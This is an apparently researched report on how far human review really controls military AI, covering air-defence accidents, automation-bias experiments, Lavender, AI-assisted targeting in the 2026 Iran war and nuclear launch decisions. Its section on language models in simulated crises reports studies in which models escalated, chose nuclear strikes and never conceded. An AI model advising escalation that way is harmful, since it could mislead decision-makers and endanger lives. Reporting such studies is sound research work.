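The ship's Aegis system, which linked its radar to its weapons, had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots and transmitting a civilian identification code. But sailors in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

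Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, traced much of the error to a single reading. A sailor had left his equipment trained on the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and it picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there. The crew already expected an attack, and Fogarty concluded that after this reading, the man who relayed information to the captain unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, was watching the same aircraft as the crew and judged that it was not a threat.

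The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust the computer, though people often cite the case as an example of too much faith in one. The computer's design did make the crew's mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci disciplined nobody and rejected a proposed letter of censure for one of the ship's officers. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service in command. Although the approval had been entirely a person's decision, only the state ever paid compensation for the error.

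### The Patriot batteries

Fifteen years later, American crews made the opposite mistake. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that can classify what its radar detects and, in automatic mode, fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

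An inquiry published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004 found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery also lacked the communications gear that would have linked it to its headquarters and a wider picture of the sky. Its crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

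In the second case, the software mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018) gives reason to doubt that a last human step is a reliable safeguard. After earlier mistakes, the batteries kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a further order. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without intending to shoot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

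In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that its operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach that makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. At more than 4,000 sorties per missile, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real attacks. No one is publicly known to have faced charges over either aircraft.

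The two cases show why simply telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, is not a solution. The *Vincennes* crew needed to believe their data, while the Patriot crews needed to doubt theirs, and each crew had minutes at most to work out whether to trust the data.

### What the experiments measured

Accidents show what can go wrong but not how often. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure automation bias through an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

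People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by teaching officers enough to trust a tool but not enough to doubt it. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences for them or anyone else.

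A smaller experiment shows how strongly people can defer to a machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had volunteers play an armed drone operator deciding from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then commented on each choice. Its advice was random, but when it disagreed, people reversed themselves in roughly two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Participants could not look at the images again after receiving the advice, whereas a real operator sometimes can.

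Professionals do better than this but still often follow wrong advice from machines. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false warning of an engine fire. All of them shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

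In a 2025 trial using a tool closer to present ones, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which covered how to evaluate such advice, and they were free to ignore it. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice.

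Doctors and pilots are imperfect stand-ins for targeting officers, who work with secret intelligence and face an enemy who tries to deceive them. Few experiments on serving officers have been published, and several of those measure attitudes rather than behaviour. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed students at two US war colleges and found that officers could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. Their distrust is mildly reassuring, but it may not predict how they would act, since the pilots in Mosier's study had also said that a single warning would not be enough for them.

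### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, which he said the Israeli army had used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account:

- Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.
- The army authorised its general use after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct.
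- One officer spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and said his only role was as "a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition.

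Human Rights Watch (2026) has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. This supports the existence of such tools, but the six officers remain the source for the 20-second and 10 per cent figures. An interview in Responsible Statecraft raises the question of what Israel's human review process really consists of. The army could publish how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected, which would answer the question without revealing its sources.

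Officers measured the reported error rate by comparing the software's output with their own judgement, so it would miss any mistakes they shared with the software. It also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people whom Lavender had marked correctly. If one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone on it.

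### What an approval is worth

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 50 of the wrong targets, and a deferential reviewer catches 5. For simplicity, assume neither rejects a correct target.

| Review | Wrong targets caught | Targets approved | Wrong among those approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| One deferential reviewer | 5 | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
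| One careful reviewer | 50 | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Two careful reviewers, each catching half of what reaches them | 75 | 925 | 25 | 2.7% |

Before any review, a proposed target has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Approval by the deferential reviewer raises that to 90.5 per cent, and approval by the careful reviewer raises it to 94.7 per cent. At 20 seconds a file, the deferential reviewer finishes 1,000 files in about five and a half hours. The log then shows 1,000 human decisions, just as it would after a careful review.

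This matters for accountability as well as accuracy, because the person logged as approving a wrong strike ends up in the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Careful review of 1,000 proposals still leaves 50 wrong targets. If the software's speed leads the army to process 2,000 proposals instead, equally careful review lets through 100, as many as the original list contained before review.

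A commander cannot tell the two reviewers apart by counting rejections, because a low number could also mean that the software is good. Airports test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays and recording how many each screener finds. Similarly, a headquarters could plant known false targets among real proposals in an exercise and count how many each reviewer rejects.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as targeting software improves. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools, but when only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent. If the same holds for targeting, a reviewer will miss a larger share of the software's errors when it errs in one proposal in a hundred than when it errs in half of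 them. The total number of wrong strikes would still fall, but human review would contribute less to safety.

### The campaign against Iran

American forces used AI for targeting before 2026. According to Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, Central Command's chief technology officer said in February 2024 that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The US military had not publicly said this about individual strikes before. People reported up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

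Early evidence gives little support to the idea that AI makes strikes more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the first American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found more civilian harm after the military introduced AI, and no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The software may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe present systems, but they suggest that analysts who checked the software's identifications could have corrected many of its errors at the time.

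The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and nobody disputes that American forces used AI in it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement reported by Newswav that AI tools were sifting data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that the Maven system merged intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including the munitions to use. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

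That figure alone does not show how well the proposals were reviewed. One officer working through 1,000 proposals in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but a large headquarters has many officers, and they may have rejected many of the proposals or drawn on files prepared years earlier. The number of reviewers, the time they took and the share they rejected are not public.

On the same morning, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and Iranian state media gave higher figures. The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An investigation by the Associated Press (2026) found that at least one American missile hit the school. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment put the United States at fault. The American military opened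 a formal investigation, in which investigators were to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

Reports so far point to old data as the cause. Sources told KEYT, a California television station, that the military believed the site was a Guard naval base. An official said the contributing failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes one of them. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the military's systems did not exchange data and the note never reached the people who needed it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the first rush to blame AI was mistaken.

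In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission took a harsher view, concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The strike could still have been a mistake, because planners can deliberately target a building they wrongly believe is a base. But the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, and the Pentagon had still not released its own.

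The claim that AI selected the school is therefore only an allegation, and the sources who have spoken to reporters contradict it. The claim that the pace of AI-assisted planning left officers too little time to check is also unproven. It is more plausible, since the opening day involved so many targets, but the stale entry was years old and a slow review might have missed it too. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked in March, Central Command would not say whether AI had any part in the strike.

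If the reported cause is right, Minab is closer to the Patriot cases than to Lavender. People made the final decision, as Cooper had promised, but the data they were given was wrong. Even a reviewer who reads every line of a file cannot catch an error that isn't apparent from the file, unless they check other sources, such as recent satellite images or a public map. Without those checks, the catch rate in the calculation is close to zero for such errors.

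Witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass laws, held the hearing. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and a governance institute, but none from the armed forces. Abraham's article on Lavender went into the record. The hearing could not establish how officers had reviewed targets in Iran.

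### Remedies

Training helps with some errors and not others. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) taught students about automation bias before a simulated flying task. The students followed fewer wrong instructions, but they were just as likely to miss problems the computer had not flagged. The Pakistani doctors' 20 hours of training did not protect them from planted errors. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying the Patriot, argued that crews needed long practice in judging unusual situations, and that drilling them in the standard sequence taught them to go along with the machine. He was disappointed by how little of this advice the Army adopted.

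Skitka's group also found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. This is some of the best experimental support for answerability, since it suggests that holding people responsible can make them check more carefully, although these students had time to check.

**Interface design** has a mixed record. After the *Vincennes*, the US Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress, and its prototype displays improved experienced officers' awareness of the situation in simulated crises. Showing the machine's reasons is less reliable. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had more success reducing overreliance by making people commit to their own answer first, or wait before seeing the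 AI's, although participants disliked the designs that helped most. Targeting software could ask an officer what a building is before showing its label, but only when there is time.

**A second reviewer** adds much less than the table implies when both people look at the same screen. Skitka's group found that pairs were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss unflagged problems, and a later study of professional aircrews found the same. The table's 75 caught errors require the second person to notice things the first did not. Mammography comes closer, since two radiologists can read each scan separately before comparing, and this finds more cancers than a single reading. For Minab, a useful second reviewer would have been someone with access to the 2019 note, or someone assigned to look for evidence that the target was civilian.

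Central Command has given part of that job to software. After the strike, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is sensible in principle, because a program can compare thousands of old entries with new images, which no staff could do by hand. Officers may also become less careful, however, once a second program has confirmed the first one's output. Exercises with deliberately outdated files would show which effect is larger, but Central Command has published no such results.

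**Limits on pace** have the least direct evidence of the remedies, though most of the others depend on them. Reviewing 1,000 proposals a day for ten minutes each would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts, a modest number for a large air campaign. Ten minutes might not be enough for a crowded city block, and nobody has published a trial comparing what share of errors real targeting staff catch at different speeds. Commanders can set such a limit for planned strikes on buildings, because fixed targets leave time for review. The frigate in case A cannot use one, because its crew must respond before the incoming missiles hit.

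## Nuclear weapons: the decision to launch

Final human responsibility has its widest support in the nuclear case. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision to use these weapons to people. Israel and North Korea have made no such promise. The nuclear case is also where leaders would have the least time to exercise this responsibility, since a headquarters can slow its own strikes to give reviewers more time but cannot slow an incoming missile.

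### From detection to launch

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Its main purpose is to save land-based missiles, whose silos an enemy can locate and destroy. The idea dates back to at least 1968 in the American military, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote launch on warning into the country's nuclear war plan.

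In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, reconstructed the American procedure for responding to a Russian attack. The left and middle columns below follow his reconstruction.

| Minutes after Russia fires | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning teams receive the alert | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust and sends the data to several command centres |
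| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Software turns sensor readings into missile tracks |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference | Networks connect the conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the attack, the options and the likely deaths, and recommends a response | Computer models supply estimates prepared earlier |
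| 10–17 | The president listens to updates, deliberates and may consult others | Radars pick up the missiles, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon's war room sends the order | Networks carry the order to submarines, bombers and missile crews |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles | Computers load the targets |
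| 22–27 | Nobody can recall the missiles | Missiles leave their silos in a preset sequence |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

In Blair's schedule, the president has about seven minutes to decide, including time spent on updates. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two or three minutes at best after officers establish that the attack is real. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast could arrive sooner, leaving even less time.

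Software already takes part in almost every step except the choice to launch. The president cannot see the missiles and has to rely on what sensors, programs and officers report. The president then usually picks a response from options that planners wrote in advance, each covering many targets. In the terms used for other weapons, choosing an option is closer to approving a large attack once than to approving every target.

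People also make errors. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Much of the hurry comes from the decision to protect the silos. On Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have exploded. A president who waited would probably lose most of the land-based missiles but could still retaliate if orders reached the submarines.

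Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, stresses that a president can always delay a launch and gather more information. It still opposes giving up the ability to launch promptly, arguing that this ability helps to deter an attack and that waiting could, in some circumstances, leave the country worse off. It recommends better-prepared advisers, earlier warning, and forces and communications that can survive a first strike, and also suggests better tools for presenting information to the president. Survivable forces would do the most for human judgement, because they give the president less reason to decide quickly, whereas better displays only help the president use the limited time available.

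### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

An attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could give an order. Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this risk through predelegation, which means authorising subordinates in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. He signed a wider authorisation in May 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had detailed instructions. They could order nuclear strikes if an attack left no time for the president to decide or made it impossible to reach him.

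In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions to commanders in 1968, so that they could no longer answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The public learned the details only from documents declassified around 2000.

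Predelegation consists almost entirely of prior authorisation. Named officers were authorised in advance to use nuclear weapons within written limits, and no machine decided anything. But no elected leader would have judged the actual attack, and the condition for acting was ambiguous, since a dead telephone line can mean a destroyed capital or a broken cable. A pledge that humans will decide would allow this arrangement. Britain still has a similar one, in which each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

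### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond. Their answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The best-known account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who drew on Yarynich and other insiders for his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. They describe these steps:

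1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to act, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

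According to Hoffman, designers also considered a fully automatic version, which the Soviet leadership rejected. Former officials whom an American contractor interviewed in the early 1990s disagreed about this, and at least one described a system that could launch without anyone's decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. The evidence for the officers in the bunker is good testimony about the 1980s, but Russia has not published how the system works now, so nobody outside Russia can check whether that testimony still applies.

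Even on Yarynich's account, the officers would have had little information on which to base their decision. The system would have indicated that their country was under nuclear attack and their superiors were silent, but they would have had no independent way to confirm either. Yarynich also offered a serious defence of Perimeter. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so delegating the decision to retaliate could give them more time to assess the warning.

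### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had probably triggered the warning.

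Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars showed no missiles. He therefore relied on information that the alarm did not contain, including what he knew about American strategy and the equipment.

A simple calculation shows why that knowledge matters. Suppose the satellites would always detect a real attack but also raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1 per cent of the time. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is real about half the time. These numbers are invented, but for any warning system, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded, which a sensor cannot measure. False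 alarms are therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when people are most likely to believe them.

Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and he could not launch anything. They would have looked at other information, including the radars, before the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov decided whether to launch. The common claim that Petrov saved the world therefore goes beyond the evidence. Petrov said that he had not been certain, and that his colleagues, who unlike him had purely military training, might have passed the warning on as real. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log up to date during the alarm.

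The incident shows that a person can recognise a machine's error that the machine has not flagged, even under great pressure, but not how often people manage it. On 1 September, less than four weeks earlier, Soviet officers had ordered a fighter pilot to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. The decision was entirely human, and the aircraft was in sight. There is also a selection problem, because a false alarm that someone believed might have led to a nuclear war that left nobody to record it.

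### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to have proposed letting a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Researchers have still tested how these models behave in crises, partly because officials might use them as advisers.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with models that are now obsolete. Eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even when the scenario began without a conflict. Among the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, two never used nuclear weapons and two did so in about 0.2 per cent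 of their actions or less. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, did so in about 7 per cent of its actions. It once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers called the work a proof of concept.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. The scenario was a confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan, without nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but some were also more willing to let an AI-enabled weapon select targets.

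The simulated debates did not reproduce real ones well, and a president would not have heard real disagreement from these models. The simulated advisers agreed with each other almost all the time, and making them all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect on the results.

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline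 and in all of its games with one.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases resulted from Payne's rules, which turned a small share of nuclear moves into more extreme ones to represent accidents. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn. A player who held back would tend to lose territory, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. People did not play the same game, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons under these rules.

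A larger study found much more restraint. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games averaged about 31 individual choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹), which is only half the share Payne observed. The rest of the gap must come from the game's rules, the pressure that builds up over many turns, or differences between the models.

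Neither study can predict what a model would advise in a real alert. In the game, the models had no ambiguous radar data, no officers to question and no hotline to the other capital, and nobody died when they chose wrongly. Jensen and colleagues posed single multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison either.

Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who consulted such a model with a few minutes to decide would see one of those answers and would not know that another attempt might have produced the opposite advice.

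### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in a joint statement of July 2022. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Including "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that leaders receive. They issued the statement for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and five may keep theirs while negotiating on disarmament.

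At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the *decision* to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said so together, but the leaders signed no treaty and set up no means of checking compliance.

Congress put a related principle into law a month later. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Biden signed the act on 23 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The safeguards include the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*.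 A positive action is one that somebody must take, such as turning a key, rather than a failure to stop a machine.

The Lima statement that Biden and Xi agreed on covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the FY2025 NDAA covers what people do to carry out that decision, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two as the same policy. The statute uses the word "should" and sets no penalty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

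The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026, in its defence bill for 2027. It would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. A vote to open debate on the bill failed in July by 50 votes to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). On 8 December the committee released a text negotiated from its bill and the one the House had passed (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Congress will vote on this negotiated text instead of the June draft.

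In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications that called on nuclear-armed states to maintain human control. Well over 100 states voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Both had already endorsed human control in some form, so they presumably objected to the resolution and not to the principle. Such resolutions are not binding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, the latest of which met in New York in April and May 2026, can adopt a final document only by consensus, so a single nuclear power can block stricter wording. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

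### Software that advises the president

Suppose a future warning program combines satellite and radar data and rates an attack as 97 per cent certain. Another program ranks the possible responses and forecasts the deaths from each. An officer reads both results to the president, who accepts the first option on the list, and crews turn the keys. Because the president made the decision and crews carried it out, the launch would satisfy the Lima statement, the 2025 statute's requirement of positive action and the Senate committee's ban. Yet nearly everything the president knew about the attack and the options would have come from software.

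The 2022 statement comes closest to covering this case, but "involvement" can mean very little. An officer who reads out a score is involved in informing the president. The officer has control only if they can question the score within a minute or two, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

Better software could still help. A program that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his dilemma, and earlier detection would give a president more time. But such software would be hard to test because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test it largely on simulated ones. Simulations can also be mistaken for real attacks. In November 1979, a training scenario running on American warning computers appeared on officers' screens as a real Soviet attack, and they needed several minutes to establish that it was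 not.

Holding people answerable also offers less protection with nuclear weapons than with other weapons. A commander who misuses a drone may face an inquiry, but after a large nuclear exchange there might be no courts, voters or surviving records of the software's recommendations.

### One person's authority

American law and practice give the president alone the authority to decide on a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the president may ask military advisers for their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time during exercises and real alerts, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their opinion.

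Supporters of sole authority argue that it keeps nuclear weapons under elected civilian control, and that requiring a second person's approval could delay a response until it was too late. They add that an enemy might try to kill or isolate that person. Critics reply that one leader may be ill, drunk, enraged or misinformed. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to do so. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that officers could refuse an illegal nuclear order, but he could not say exactly what would happen next.

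The argument from speed applies mainly to retaliation. A president considering a first nuclear strike normally has hours or days to decide, and reformers have concentrated on that case. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey have repeatedly proposed a law that would require Congress to declare war and expressly authorise such a strike. In 2018, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested requiring the defense secretary to confirm that a first-use order is authentic and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. Their proposal is more compatible with secrecy and surprise, but a determined president could dismiss and replace both officials.

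## How military doctrine and national law state the principle

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch. For weapons that choose their own targets, a Pentagon directive spreads responsibility across many officials. In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive.

### Whom Directive 3000.09 makes responsible

The latest published rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. A directive is an internal order. It binds everyone in the department, but a deputy secretary of defense can replace it with a signature. It gives people duties at each stage of a weapon's life:

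- The civilian heads of the armed services oversee the weapon's design, testing and legal review, and certify that its operators have the necessary training.
- Senior Pentagon officials decide whether to develop most new kinds of autonomous weapon, and later whether to field them.
- Combatant commanders may use a weapon only in ways that match its testing and approval.
- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

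Nobody on this list has final responsibility for a particular attack. The directive also applies the department's 2020 principles on AI, under which its personnel, including engineers, admirals and operators, remain responsible for developing, deploying and using the technology. The directive therefore requires prior authorisation but leaves courts-martial and inquiries to determine who is answerable. CNN reports that the wider law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to make them.

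Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive actually sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, and Lawfare found that the belief that it does is widespread even inside the Defense Department. The official was more accurate in adding that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software, though that chain runs from a lieutenant to the president.

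### What "appropriate levels" requires

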